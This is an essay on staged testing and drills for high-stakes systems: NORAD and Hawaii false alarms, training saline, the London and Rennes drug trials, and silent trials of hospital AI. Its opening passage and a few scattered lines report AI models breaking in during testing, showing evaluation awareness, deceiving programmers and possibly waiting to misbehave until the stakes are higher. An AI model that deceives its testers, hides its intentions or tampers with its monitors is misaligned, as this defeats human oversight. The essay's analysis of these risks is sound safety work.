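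There is some evidence that this works. OpenAI paused internal use of a model designed for long tasks after a series of incidents and built new tests from those failures. It found that doing better on these tests led to safer behavior in live use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 3, 2026) also includes monitoring of internal use among its methods, so measurement continues after testing. Experience with smaller failures also changed Anthropic's estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, which it raised from "very low" to "low" after the cyber incidents.

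Gradual steps only help if someone notices the failures. In early 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's assessment of the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would sabotage its developers' work. METR thought that evaluation awareness might have weakened the test results, and wrote that it would have been less confident in its conclusion if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without major incidents. Nobody knew at the time that an unfinished version of the same model had carried out a break-in during a test in January. METR's statement was accurate because it was about public use, but the break-in shows that a lack of reported incidents does not mean that none happened.

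Raising the stakes slowly also works better against some kinds of failure than others. A careless model will probably make mistakes when little is at stake, as the Claude models did, and developers can correct them. A model that was deliberately waiting for a better opportunity would have a clean record at every level below the one it was waiting for, so 3,000 successes would be little evidence of how it would handle the next task. Researchers have not found a released model doing this, and Anthropic found no sign that the models in its four incidents were pursuing goals of their own. But the statistics apply to the next level only if its tasks are similar to those at the last, and Yudkowsky disputes that they are.

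Developers can at least avoid steps that change the kind of risk and not just its size. A company that lets an agent answer email for 1,000 customers instead of 100 risks more of the same mistakes. If the company lets the agent edit the software that monitors it, a single failure could also leave the company unable to detect the next one.

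## When a drill reaches the live system: NORAD 1979 and Hawaii 2018

Armed forces and emergency agencies often run attack drills on the same equipment that would report a real attack, to check that the screens, lines and switches work. They label a drill by saying "exercise" before and after a message, turning on a light in the command post, or giving staff a few days' notice. Such labels did not prevent false alarms at US missile warning centers in 1979 or in Hawaii in 2018. Officers at the warning centers could check other instruments and worked out within minutes that there was no attack, but people in Hawaii waited 38 minutes for an official correction to reach their phones.

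### November 9, 1979

NORAD, the joint US and Canadian command that watches for attacks on North America, processed missile warnings on computers inside Cheyenne Mountain, Colorado. It sent the results to other command posts, including those of the Pentagon and Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled US nuclear bombers and land-based missiles. On November 9, 1979, the screens showed about 1,400 Soviet missiles on their way, according to the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents.

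The missiles on the displays came from a test. Britain's Ministry of Defence (1979) sent the prime minister's office a Pentagon statement that at 10:50 a.m. Eastern time NORAD had loaded a tape simulating an attack, and that a "possible mechanical malfunction" had sent it to other commands. The U.S. Space Force describes a planned test of new warning software and says the test was supposed to use an offline backup system. Nobody has established how the data reached the live displays. After four months of investigation, NORAD's commander, James Hartinger (1980), reported that his staff could not reproduce the failure and did not know whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

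Popular accounts are more definite. UPI (2019) reports that a lieutenant colonel put a war-games tape into the wrong machine, and Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, blames a technician with a training tape. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) rejects the wrong-tape story because the simulation was part of a legitimate software test. A careless operator would need better training, but if the simulation leaked from an authorized test, whoever allowed such tests so close to the live system is at least partly at fault.

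### How the officers found out

The staff in Cheyenne Mountain could not tell at first that the attack was simulated, and they began the procedures for a real one. In *NORAD False Alarm* (1979), William Odom, a White House military aide, forwarded the explanation that Defense Secretary Harold Brown wrote for President Carter. Brown reported that officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed anomalies in less than 60 seconds, and that NORAD's staff began to see them after about a minute. The warning satellites were working normally and showed no launches. The display showed more than 200 missiles coming from submarines, but the radars that should have tracked them detected none.

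These checks worked because the tape had entered the system downstream of the sensors, so it could change what the computers displayed but not the data the satellites collected. In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) explain that the satellites detect the heat of a rocket engine while the radars track the missile itself, so a single error is unlikely to cause false readings in both. Some of the sensors also sent their data directly to the other command posts, bypassing NORAD's computers.

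Staff at Fylingdales, a British radar station in the same warning network, saw nothing on their own screens. They were also more suspicious of the warning because they knew NORAD had just been running an exercise with frequent changes to the displays. That knowledge helped on November 9, but it could have delayed their response if a real attack had begun during an exercise.

The procedures also limited the response while officers checked the warning. The Pentagon called a threat assessment conference, which brings in senior officers. They judged the next step, a missile attack conference that includes the president, unnecessary. Ten fighters and the president's emergency command plane took off, but the president was not aboard.

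Accounts differ on how US forces responded. Wright says missile crews went on heightened alert and bomber crews went to their planes, but Brown told Carter that no US nuclear forces had raised their alert level. Bomber crews did start their engines during a false alarm in June 1980, so Wright may have combined the two events. In its *Telegram From the Department of State to the U.S. Mission* (1979), the State Department told US allies that the fighters had taken off because of an earlier alert. The National Security Archive, citing the political scientist Scott Sagan, says there was no earlier alert.

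Brown said it took less than six minutes to reach a firm conclusion. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* counts eight minutes from the appearance of the test data to NORAD's formal assessment that no attack was under way. According to the British letter, NORAD called the warning false within a minute. These figures may all be roughly right, since officers could suspect an error well before they were ready to certify it.

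The best-known story about that day is probably misdated. Robert Gates, later defense secretary, wrote that Odom woke Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, at three in the morning to report some 250 Soviet missiles. In Gates's account, Odom called again to raise the number to 2,200, and Brzezinski was a minute from calling the president when Odom called a third time to say that other systems showed nothing. The National Security Archive dates the calls to November 9, but that day's alarm came at mid-morning in Washington. The false alarm of June 3, 1980 fits the story better because it started at 2:26 a.m. and put stray twos on the displays, which is consistent with the figure of 2,200.

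Independent sensors are a strong check, but they also raise false alarms. In October 1979, a radar mistook a falling rocket body for a missile, and in March 1980 one missile in a Soviet training launch appeared to be heading for the United States. If a similar false alarm had occurred during the test, a real sensor would have seemed to confirm part of the simulated attack. Hart and Goldwater raised the opposite worry, that officers busy tracing false data might mishandle a real attack that followed.

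The checks could also prevent mistakes only by people who could see the results. Soviet officers who saw US aircraft take off would not have known that a test tape was responsible. Soviet leaders learned of the alarm from the press, if not before, and Leonid Brezhnev wrote to Carter that it was "fraught with a tremendous danger".

### Taking the tests off the live system

NORAD knew before the accident that testing near the live system was risky. Its officers later told Senator Hart that they had asked for a separate computer for testing and been refused for lack of funds. After November 9, the approvals for a separate test center took less than two months instead of the usual 12 to 18. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by the auditors of the US Congress, puts the center's cost at $16 million. The center was in Colorado Springs, away from the mountain, and its computers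 were equivalent to the live ones but not electrically connected to them.

The center did not begin operating until September 29, 1980. In the meantime, NORAD relied on a rule that nobody could connect the test computer to the main system without warning everyone concerned. Brown told Carter that this had eliminated the possibility of a recurrence. Less than four months later, test data passed as real by other routes on two consecutive days.

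The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) describes both events. On March 5, the computer at a new radar site treated a simulated target as real. On March 6, the technical boundary failed again when someone at a satellite ground station in Australia put a switch in the wrong position, which sent test data out as real. The Joint Chiefs blamed the operator in Australia, but according to a Pentagon memorandum written the same day, staff in the United States had ordered the wrong setting.

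But the labels worked on March 6. NORAD had briefed participants and users 72 hours ahead, turned on lights in its command post to show that a test was in progress, and kept a voice line open to everyone receiving the data. The recipients learned of the mistake immediately, and no forces reacted. These labels reached the people who would receive the test data if it leaked, and they were separate from the data, so the fault that leaked it could not remove them.

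The false alarms of June 1980 began with a test message that closely resembled a real warning. To check its lines, NORAD constantly sent the other command posts an attack report with zeros for the numbers of missiles. On June 3, a faulty chip replaced some of the zeros with twos, and SAC ordered its bomber crews to start their engines. Three days later, NORAD ran the live system in the same configuration to find the fault. It found the fault, but the test caused another false alarm, and the bomber crews started their engines again.

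NORAD then replaced the blank attack report with an ordinary communications message that had no field for the number of missiles. This was a better fix than labeling the report "test", because it removed the field that the chip had corrupted. NORAD also installed a display that let its staff see, for the first time, what it was sending to other commands. SAC told its duty officer to compare NORAD's data with direct sensor data, under most conditions, before alerting the crews.

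### Hawaii, January 13, 2018

Hawaii's emergency management agency ran regular missile drills as the state prepared for a possible North Korean attack. *Report and Recommendations on Hawaii Emergency Management Agency*, published in April 2018 by the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US broadcasting and telephone networks, describes how one drill, labeled in contradictory terms, went wrong.

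The night supervisor decided to hold an unannounced drill just after 8 a.m., as the day shift took over, because a real attack might come at such an awkward moment. The day supervisor knew about a drill but thought it was for the departing night shift, so was not there to supervise. The night supervisor posed as US Pacific Command and played a recording over the telephone. It began and ended with "exercise, exercise, exercise", but the middle contained the text of a real alert, including the sentence "This is not a drill."

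The other officers on duty understood that it was a drill, but the one at the alert terminal later said in a written statement that he had believed the attack was real. He chose the live missile alert from a drop-down menu that also contained the test version. When the software displayed the prompt "Are you sure that you want to send this Alert?", he clicked yes. At 8:07, people across the state received an alert on their phones and televisions that a ballistic missile was on its way and that they should take shelter immediately. The message ended with the same statement that this was not a drill.

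That sentence was meant to distinguish a real attack from practice, but it was part of the standard alert text, so anyone who rehearsed with the full text would repeat it. The spoken "exercise" worked only if the listener heard and remembered it. A label that stayed in view, such as NORAD's light, would have been harder to miss.

Investigators were unsure whether to believe the officer. Next TV's *FCC* reports that the commission's preliminary investigation left open whether he mistook the drill for an attack or knew it was a drill and sent the alert by accident. A separate screen for drills might not have helped if he misunderstood the recording, since he would have gone to the live one on purpose. Clearer wording in the recording would not have stopped him from choosing the wrong item by accident. The confirmation question was little use in either case. He would have said yes if he believed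 in the attack, and because the question did not say which alert he was about to send, he would also have said yes if he thought he had selected the test.

Requiring a second person's approval would probably have stopped the alert whichever explanation is right, because the officer's colleagues knew it was a drill. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *FCC's final report on false missile alert cites human error* quotes the commission's finding that a single officer could send a missile alert to the public without anyone else's confirmation. The agency has since required two people to approve both tests and live alerts. Two officers who hear the same misleading recording could still make the same mistake. Calling back Pacific Command, the supposed source, would be a more independent check, but it would use up some of the roughly 20 minutes a missile from North Korea would take to arrive.

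### Thirty-eight minutes

The agency realized its mistake almost immediately because its own staff received the alert on their phones. It canceled the alert at 8:12, which stopped further transmission but did not notify people who had already received it. It posted a denial on social media at 8:20 and sent a correction through the alert system at 8:45.

The delay was mostly a failure of planning. The agency had a prepared message for an attack but none for a false alarm, so staff had to decide which kind of message to use and then write it. Nicole McGinnis (2018) of the FCC said the delay made the panic worse in *Hawaii False Missile Alert*, her written testimony to a Senate committee. Hawaii's investigators blamed weak management controls and poor software design as well as human factors, according to NPSTC's *FCC, Hawaii Issue Reports on False Alert*.

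Meanwhile, the public had to look for its own evidence. Some residents doubted the alert because they saw little news coverage and heard no outdoor sirens, which the state had not sounded. In a later survey, 28% of respondents said they had believed the message at first, 45% had been unsure and 27% had not believed it. The doubters were right, but in a real attack the same reasoning could have kept them from taking shelter. Unlike the NORAD officers, who could delay a decision while they checked the radars, a family told to take shelter at once loses time by checking.

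The FCC also noted that alert software commonly puts practice and live messages behind separate log-ins or in separate applications, often with different colors. This separation makes a slip less likely even when the user isn't paying attention to labels, but it can't help a user who is convinced that the attack is real.

### Practice saline in real patients

In 2014, patients were given simulated saline, a training product that looked like the real one. It is salt water in an intravenous (IV) bag, which medical trainees use to practice giving fluids to mannequins, and it isn't sterile because no one is supposed to receive it. *Adverse Events Associated with Administration of Simulation Intravenous Fluids to Patients* (Robyn, Hunter and colleagues, 2015), a report published by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, describes two patients who received it at an urgent care clinic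 in New York State. Both developed a fever during the infusion and went to the hospital. One developed sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and a dangerous disorder of blood clotting, but both survived.

The clinic had ordered the bags through its normal medical supplier, and staff gave the fluid without noticing that it was for training. The Huffington Post's *Fake IV Fluids Not Intended for Human Use* (2015) reports that the bags were labeled as 0.9% sodium chloride, the name of the real product. The label made the bags realistic for trainees, but it also made them look correct to a nurse who checked the name and concentration before an infusion. Real saline had also been scarce for about a year, which may have made buyers more willing to accept an unfamiliar brand.

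State health officials learned of the two patients on December 23, 2014, and the US Food and Drug Administration warned health workers a week later. By early February, at least 17 patients across the country had fallen ill. Sterile and nonsterile salt water look the same in a bag, so clinic staff had no equivalent of NORAD's radars, and the first independent evidence was the patients' fever.

A larger warning on the bag would help only if a busy nurse read it. Suppliers could keep training products out of the catalogs that clinics order from, which would separate them from real products earlier and more reliably. Manufacturers could also dye the fluid or fit the bags with connectors that don't attach to real IV lines, though trainees would practice with slightly different equipment. Making the practice fluid sterile would cost more, but it would keep the training realistic and make a mix-up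 much less likely to make anyone ill.

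## The first human doses of a new drug: London 2006 and Rennes 2016

The patients in New York State did not know that their saline was a training product, but researchers must tell volunteers in a drug trial that a substance is experimental before they agree to take it. The volunteers still take a risk because a drug affects anyone who takes it, whereas a hospital can test diagnostic software in shadow mode, running it silently alongside its doctors. The first human trials of new drugs in London in 2006 and in Rennes, France, in 2016 badly harmed healthy volunteers. Regulators had approved both trials, and the researchers had largely followed the approved plans.

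### From animal tests to large trials

Developers first test a compound on cells and animals, looking for the highest dose that does no harm. In phase 1 trials, they give it to people, often healthy volunteers, to learn which doses are tolerable and how the body handles the drug. In phase 2, they look for signs that it helps patients. In phase 3, they test it on much larger groups before a regulator decides whether it can be sold. Doctors keep reporting side effects once a drug is on sale, because some are too rare to show up even in a large trial.

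Phase 1 has steps of its own. In a single ascending dose trial, each member of a small group, called a cohort, takes one dose. If all goes well, a new cohort takes a higher one. In a multiple ascending dose trial, each cohort takes its dose repeatedly, for instance once a day for ten days.

Several parties must agree before anyone takes the drug. The sponsor, usually the company developing it, submits a detailed plan called the protocol. A national regulator examines the animal results and the proposed doses, and an ethics committee considers the risks to volunteers and what the researchers will tell them. The investigator, the doctor in charge, is responsible for giving each dose. Before each higher dose, a group reviews the results so far. In early trials this group may be just the investigator and the sponsor, while large later trials often have an independent safety board.

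The volunteers must also give informed consent. Of all the people and systems in these cases, they are told most plainly that the stakes are real. They do not know whether they will receive the drug or a placebo (an inactive substitute), but they agree to that in advance, unlike the programmers whom AISI's agents deceived. They can also leave at any time. But incomplete information weakens their consent, and in both London and Rennes the volunteers lacked important information.

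### London: six men in one hour

The German company TeGenero developed the antibody TGN1412. It activated T cells, white blood cells that help direct the immune system, by binding to a receptor on their surface called CD28. Parexel, a company that runs trials for drug developers, tested TGN1412 in a unit at Northwick Park Hospital.

On March 13, 2006, eight men received infusions ten minutes apart, starting at 8 a.m. Six got the drug and two got a placebo. Suntharalingam, Perry and colleagues (2006), in *Cytokine Storm in a Phase 1 Trial of the Anti-CD28 Monoclonal Antibody*, report that five of the six developed severe headaches after 50 to 90 minutes, and that all six had back pain within 95 minutes. By then, staff had given every dose. The first man's headache could have begun no earlier than 8:50, when four men had already received the drug and a fifth was about to. If staff had waited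 two hours after dosing the first man, they would have seen his reaction and could have spared the other five.

The men had a cytokine storm, in which the immune system releases large amounts of signaling proteins. Their blood pressure fell after about four hours, and within 12 to 16 hours their lungs and kidneys were failing. All six survived, though two needed intensive organ support for 8 and 16 days. The trial unit's location on the grounds of a hospital with intensive care helped. The trial's own blood tests were less useful, because an outside laboratory analyzed the samples and the results weren't available as the crisis developed.

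The Royal Statistical Society's *Report of the Working Party on Statistical Issues in First-in-Man studies* (2007) quotes a letter sent to the ethics committee before the trial, on TeGenero's notepaper, which listed cytokine release as a possible effect and described the risk as low. The regulator's medical assessor did not question the ten-minute intervals or the plans for treating such a reaction. The assessor called the balance of benefit and risk for the volunteers "favourable", although they were healthy and had no medical benefit to gain.

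The ethics committee asked why the payment was so high, sought an immunologist's opinion and found the information sheet too technical, but it didn't question the intervals either. In March 2006, after this committee had given its approval, the health service advised ethics committees that they could generally rely on the regulator to assess safety. This avoids duplicated work, but if the regulator misses a problem, nobody else may catch it.

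According to the volunteers' information sheet, staff would stagger the doses "for practical reasons". As far as the Royal Statistical Society could establish, nobody explicitly told the men that each had a 75% chance of getting the drug because only two of the eight would get a placebo. The Society recommended that future volunteers be told everything about a trial's design except who gets which treatment.

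### Why a safety factor of 160 was not enough

TeGenero based the starting dose on tests in monkeys. According to the review article *TGN1412*, the antibody bound to CD28 in monkeys as well as in people, so the developers considered monkeys a suitable model. The monkeys tolerated weekly doses of 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight (mg/kg) for four weeks.

Jennifer Sims, a toxicologist who served on an industry task force on early trials, reconstructs the dose calculation in *Calculation of the Minimum Anticipated Biological Effect Level (MABEL)*. The table compares this calculation with one based on the lowest dose expected to have any biological effect.

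| How the dose is derived | Dose in mg/kg |
|---|---|
| Highest dose that did monkeys no harm | 50 |
| Equivalent dose for humans, adjusted for body size | 16 |
| After the usual safety factor of 10 | 1.6 |
| Dose given in London, a safety factor of 160 | 0.1 |
| Lowest dose expected to make human T cells multiply | about 0.003 |
| Dose expected to occupy 10% of the CD28 receptors | about 0.001 |

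A safety factor of 160 protects people only if they are less than 160 times as sensitive as the animals. The drug barely affected the monkeys' immune systems but caused a violent immune reaction in the volunteers. When a drug does little in an animal, a high dose that doesn't harm the animal is almost no guide to the drug's effects in people. Britain's Academy of Medical Sciences had warned in November 2005, four months before the trial, that this was the case for most antibodies of this type. The official British inquiry also attributed the harm to the drug's action on its intended target. Science Business' *New approaches needed to make sure Phase I trials are safe* reports that the inquiry found no evidence of any other cause.

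The other method starts from human biology. A dose of 0.1 mg/kg is 7 milligrams for a 70-kilogram man. Dissolved in about 2.5 liters of blood plasma, this gives a concentration of 18.7 nanomolar, a measure of the number of molecules per liter. The share of receptors that a drug occupies is roughly *C* / (*C* + *K*), where *C* is the concentration of unbound drug and *K* is the concentration at which it would occupy half of them. Here *C* is about 17.8 nanomolar, because some of the drug has already bound, and *K* is 1.88 nanomolar, so the drug would occupy about 90% of the receptors. Sims notes that this might be acceptable for a drug that blocks a receptor, but that less than 10% would have been more appropriate for one that switches CD28 on. Staying below 10% would have meant a starting dose of about 0.001 mg/kg, a hundredth of what the men received.

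This calculation was made in hindsight, and its T-cell figure comes from a related mouse antibody that may have been stronger or weaker than TGN1412. But the experiment that produced the figure appeared in a journal in 2003, so TeGenero could have made a similar estimate before the trial.

A low starting dose would not have made the drug safe, because later cohorts would have taken more. If researchers had started at 0.001 mg/kg and tripled the dose each time, the fifth increase would have taken them past 0.1 mg/kg. But the first signs of trouble would probably have been milder, and the researchers could have stopped there. This works only if the steps are small, someone looks at the results, and the drug's effects grow gradually. At Rennes, the starting dose was low and the trouble came near the top of the dose range.

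### Rennes: the fifth dose level

BIA 10-2474, a possible painkiller from the Portuguese company Bial, blocked an enzyme that breaks down a cannabis-like substance made by the body. Companies had already developed more than ten drugs that blocked this enzyme, and some had gone through human trials. Neither Bial nor the French regulator, ANSM, rated the new drug as high-risk. Bial hired Biotrial, a French company, to run the trial.

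The Rennes trial began in July 2015 with a single dose of 0.25 milligrams. According to ANSM's *Report by the Temporary Specialist Scientific Committee* (2016), this was about a 400th of the highest dose that animal tests suggested would be harmless. In the first cohort, one volunteer received the drug and another a placebo a day before the other six received their doses. Biotrial dropped this precaution in later cohorts, but single doses of up to 100 milligrams caused no serious harm, nor did ten daily doses of 2.5, 5, 10 or 20 milligrams.

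On January 6, 2016, a new cohort started on 50 milligrams a day, despite good reasons to hesitate. The expert committee found that 5 milligrams had already blocked the enzyme almost completely, so the volunteers were taking ten times the amount needed for the intended effect. The previous increases had each doubled the daily dose, and this one multiplied it by two and a half. Bial and Biotrial also approved the increase before they had measurements of how the drug had built up in the blood of the 20-milligram cohort.

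Nobody in the earlier cohorts had taken more than 200 milligrams in total. The fifth daily dose brought the new cohort's total to 250 milligrams. One volunteer fell ill that day, Sunday, January 10. Doctors at the trial center saw him four times and sent him to the hospital in the evening. At 8 the next morning, Biotrial gave the seven others their sixth dose, five receiving the drug and two a placebo. Bial and Biotrial suspended the trial that afternoon. Between Wednesday and Friday, all five of these volunteers on the drug went to the hospital, four with serious neurological symptoms. The man who had fallen ill on Sunday died.

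### Who knew, and who could stop

The hospital knew on Monday morning that the man had become worse in the early hours, but it had no part in running the trial. Biotrial could have withheld the sixth dose, but although the man had been in the hospital for more than ten hours, it didn't call to ask about him. Christine d'Autume and Gilles Duhamel, the government inspectors who investigated the case, called this a major failing in *Enquête sur des incidents graves* (2016) and did not accept that the hospital shared the blame.

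ANSM's experts inferred from the Monday dose that Biotrial had not thought the drug could be responsible for the man's illness. But the inspectors found that Biotrial had recognized a possible link when he went to the hospital. The inspectors' account is probably more reliable, because their job was to investigate Biotrial's conduct, while the experts' task was mainly scientific.

The other volunteers could have stopped too, by refusing the dose. But Biotrial told them nothing about the sick man's condition before they took it. Their information sheet had promised them any significant news that might affect their willingness to continue, and French law required Biotrial to ask for their consent again. By Monday morning, the man's illness had changed the trial they had agreed to in early January.

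The regulator could have stepped in but heard nothing until Thursday. The inspectors also called this delay a major failing, though they admitted the reporting rules were vague.

The protocol had no rule for stopping a cohort partway through its ten days, which was the decision Biotrial faced on Monday. It required Bial and Biotrial to stop raising the dose if at least half of a cohort had "severe" reactions, defined as reactions that kept people from their daily activities. Two of the eight people in the cohort were on a placebo, so four of the six taking the drug would have had to react that badly. The protocol also had no threshold for "serious" events, such as those that endanger life or put someone in the hospital.

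It is hard to tell how much harm the sixth dose did, because the five volunteers who received it had already taken as much of the drug as the man who died. The inspectors' criticism doesn't depend on the amount of harm, since Biotrial could not have known on Monday whether another dose was safe.

d'Autume and Duhamel concluded that the protocol had complied with the rules and still had not protected the volunteers well enough. Biotrial rejected their findings and complained that it had not had a fair chance to respond, according to Le Quotidien du Pharmacien's *Biotrial doit fournir un plan d'action*. The health minister gave the company a month to produce a plan of action or lose permission to run phase 1 trials at the site.

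### The rules that followed

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) wrote a guideline on first human trials in 2007, after London, and revised it after Rennes. EMA's *Guideline on strategies to identify and mitigate risks* (2017) took effect in February 2018, and in August 2026 EMA's *Strategies to identify and mitigate risks for first-in-human and early clinical trials*, the agency's web page on the subject, still listed it as the current version. Sponsors can depart from much of it if they give scientific reasons. Its main provisions correspond closely to what went wrong:

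- The starting dose for healthy volunteers should normally be too low to have the drug's intended effect.
- In every cohort, one person takes a single dose before the rest, if necessary alongside one person on a placebo. Researchers then wait and review the results. Doctors call this sentinel dosing.
- Dosing stops immediately if one healthy volunteer has a serious reaction that is at least possibly due to the drug, or if two in the same cohort have severe ones.
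- A review group approves each higher dose in writing, after seeing the previous cohort's results.
- Volunteers hear about a serious reaction before their next dose.

The stopping rule would have required Biotrial to stop on Sunday evening if it had recognized a possible link. But the rule depends on someone's judgment about the cause, so an investigator who decides that an illness is a coincidence can continue the trial, just as OpenAI's on-call staff let a suspicious run continue because it came from a hacking test.

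Sentinel dosing would have helped greatly in London, where the drug acted within two hours, and probably much less in Rennes. If a sentinel in Rennes had started one day early and fallen ill on the fifth day, the others would have avoided their fifth and sixth doses. But only one of the six people on the drug became ill that quickly, so the sentinel would most likely have been someone else. To give a useful warning, the sentinel would have had to take most of the ten-day course before the others started.

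Each higher dose must pass a review, but the review is usually not independent. The sponsor and investigator can run it themselves, and EMA only advises them to consider including outside experts. They need the regulator's approval again to exceed the maximum exposure set in the protocol or to shorten the time for review. They can lengthen the review without new approval if the protocol allows it. Similarly, they can resume dosing after a halt without new approval only if the protocol already covers the situation.

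The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published a five-step method for choosing a starting dose in July 2005, eight months before the London trial. Developers find the highest harmless dose in each animal species, convert it to a human dose, choose the most suitable species, divide by at least ten, and then adjust for the dose at which the drug becomes active. With the data on human T cells, the last step could have led TeGenero to a much lower dose. Researchers still use the method. *Safety, Tolerability and Pharmacokinetics of the eNAMPT-Neutralizing ALT-100 Mab in Healthy Volunteers* describes an antibody trial that followed it and also dosed two people ahead of the others in each cohort. Some developers now calculate the starting dose with both the animal method and the lowest-effect method. *Determination of starting dose of the T cell-redirecting bispecific antibody ERY974* reports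 that, for this cancer drug, the animal method gave 3.2 nanograms (billionths of a gram) per kilogram and the lowest-effect method gave 4.9, and that the developers chose 3.

### What the caution costs

Most of these precautions take little time compared with the rest of a trial. In London, a two-hour wait after dosing the first man would have fitted into the same day. The Rennes trial took six months to reach its fifth level of repeated dosing, at three to four weeks per level. Dosing one volunteer a day before the others in each of the 13 planned cohorts that lacked a sentinel would have added about two weeks.

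Stronger versions of these precautions take longer. Having a sentinel finish the full ten days before the others started would have added about two months over the six planned levels of repeated dosing. A lower starting dose also means more cohorts. Five extra cohorts in London, at one or two weeks each, would have taken five to ten weeks.

The longest delays came after the accidents and affected other drugs. In January 2016, the FDA halted all trials of drugs that blocked the same enzyme as BIA 10-2474. One of them, a trial for social anxiety, was paused until December, according to *The effects of inhibition of fatty acid amide hydrolase (FAAH) by JNJ-42165279*. The halt was reasonable, since nobody yet knew whether the whole class was dangerous. Researchers later found that the Rennes drug had caused harm by acting on something other than its intended target, and they cleared the rest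 of the class. But *What we have learned about the endocannabinoid system in developmental psychopathology* reports that many of the paused trials never finished.

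## Shadow mode: hospital algorithms and driverless cars

A hospital can try a new prediction program on patients in shadow mode without the risks of a first drug dose, as long as the staff don't see the predictions. Carmakers do something similar when they run driving software in the background while a person drives. Shadow mode finds faults that tests on old data miss, but it can't show how people will respond to the software or what would happen if the software acted. Driverless-car companies learned some of that only after they removed the human driver.

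### How a silent trial works

A silent trial, the hospital version of shadow mode, comes after developers have trained a model on some old records and tested it on others. The hospital connects the model to its live data, so the model receives each scan or test result as it arrives, including late, incomplete and badly formatted ones. The system stores the model's prediction for each patient where clinical staff can't see it. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes a silent trial at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London, where a model predicted the length of stay for 1,052 admissions over six months.

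Staff treat patients as usual, and researchers later compare the predictions with what happened. They can also check whether the necessary data arrives in time and whether the number of alerts would overwhelm a ward. The hospital then decides whether to switch the model on. *From static snapshots to longitudinal trajectories*, a review of AI in reproductive medicine, recommends a small pilot with staff and then a study with a comparison group. It also advises hospitals to write rollback rules in advance and to suspend a model if its performance falls outside set limits.

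### The kidney model in Toronto

Some babies have hydronephrosis, a swelling of the kidney caused by poor drainage of urine. It often goes away on its own, but some babies have an obstruction that needs surgery. Doctors tell the two apart by repeating ultrasound scans for several years and sometimes by using more invasive tests that involve catheters and radiation. Researchers at Toronto's Hospital for Sick Children trained a model to predict from ultrasound images which kidneys would need surgery. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes their test of the model on new patients.

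On images held back from the original data, the model had an AUROC of 0.90. AUROC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen obstructed kidney a higher score than a randomly chosen unobstructed one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The researchers then ran the model silently from August to December 2020 on 523 kidney scans from 150 children. Its AUROC was 0.50, and it classified every kidney as obstructed.

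The researchers first suspected a change in the patients, who were younger than those in the original data (35 weeks on average, against 61) and more often had an obstructed right kidney. Giving the model each child's age and the side of the kidney raised the score only to 0.51. The main cause was that the original images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs. When the researchers converted the new images to JPEGs, the score rose to 0.85.

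They had found this fix using the trial's own data, so they needed new patients to confirm it. They retrained the model and ran a second silent trial on 711 scans from 202 children. The model scored 0.91 and caught 97% of the obstructed kidneys, but it correctly cleared only 54% of the others. These percentages imply that it would have flagged about 366 scans, of which roughly 73, or one in five, showed a kidney that needed surgery. That may be acceptable if a flag leads only to another ultrasound, but if it leads to a test that uses a catheter, the model could cause some of the tests it was designed to prevent. The silent trial can't show what flags would lead to, because no doctor saw one.

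Doctors would probably have noticed a model that flagged every child, but a smaller drop in performance is harder to spot. *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events* (Gallifant, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that searches cancer patients' notes for side effects of immunotherapy. On old notes, it scored 0.92 out of 1 for detecting current side effects, on a measure that penalizes both missed cases and false alarms. During three months of silent use on 884 new notes, it scored 0.72 for current side effects. The second score also covers judgments about the cause of each side effect and how certain it was, so part of the drop comes from the change in measure. The researchers attribute the drop to changes in the patients and in how doctors wrote their notes.

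### What changes when staff see the predictions

*High Time for Pathology AI* points out that a silent run can't directly establish whether a tool reduces workload. Gallifant and colleagues therefore followed their silent run with a randomized study in which 17 staff members reviewed notes with and without the system. With the system, the median time per note fell from 428 seconds to 242, and reviewers agreed with each other much more often. That agreement doesn't establish accuracy, since people who accept the same suggestion will agree even when it is wrong. The share of notes they got completely right also rose, but the increase was only just statistically significant.

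Using a model can also distort later measurements of it. Suppose a model warns that a patient will develop sepsis, and the staff give antibiotics in time to prevent it. The warning then looks like a false alarm. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) cites a study which found that this feedback can make a successful model seem to get worse. If a hospital retrained the model on such records, the model could stop giving useful warnings.

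El Arab and colleagues looked for research on medical AI after the development stage, and only 18 of the 628 records they screened qualified. Most came from high-income countries, and many concerned medical imaging. An earlier review of silent trials, published in February 2026, found wide variation in how hospitals run them. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) reports that some of these trials used measures with no clinical value and that there are no formal guidelines. Melissa McCradden, who worked on both this review and the Toronto trial, wants silent trials to become mandatory. Such a requirement would achieve little without a standard for passing. The Toronto model, for example, was useless in its first trial even though it caught 100% of obstructed kidneys.

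### Do patients have to agree?

Volunteers must consent to a drug trial, but a silent trial doesn't change a patient's treatment, and its main risk is to privacy. US rules let an ethics board waive consent if the research meets five conditions, listed in *Disentangling informing participants from obtaining their consent*. These include that the risk is minimal, that the study would be impracticable without the waiver, and that researchers inform participants afterward where appropriate. Studies in shadow mode typically qualify for a faster ethics review, according to *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research*.

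Some hospital projects may get no ethics review because the hospital classifies them as quality control. Pilar Ossorio, a bioethicist quoted in *Patients aren’t being told about the AI systems advising their care*, says there is no clear line between research and hospital operations.

Ethics boards have waived consent even for trials in which staff see the predictions. Four South Korean hospitals did so for a system that warns of cardiac arrest, according to *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients*. The investigators argued that the risk was minimal because doctors could ignore the recommendations, and that asking every inpatient for consent was not feasible and might bias the sample. The practical argument is strong. The argument about risk is weaker, because the investigators hope the warnings will change what doctors do, and those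 changes could also make care worse.

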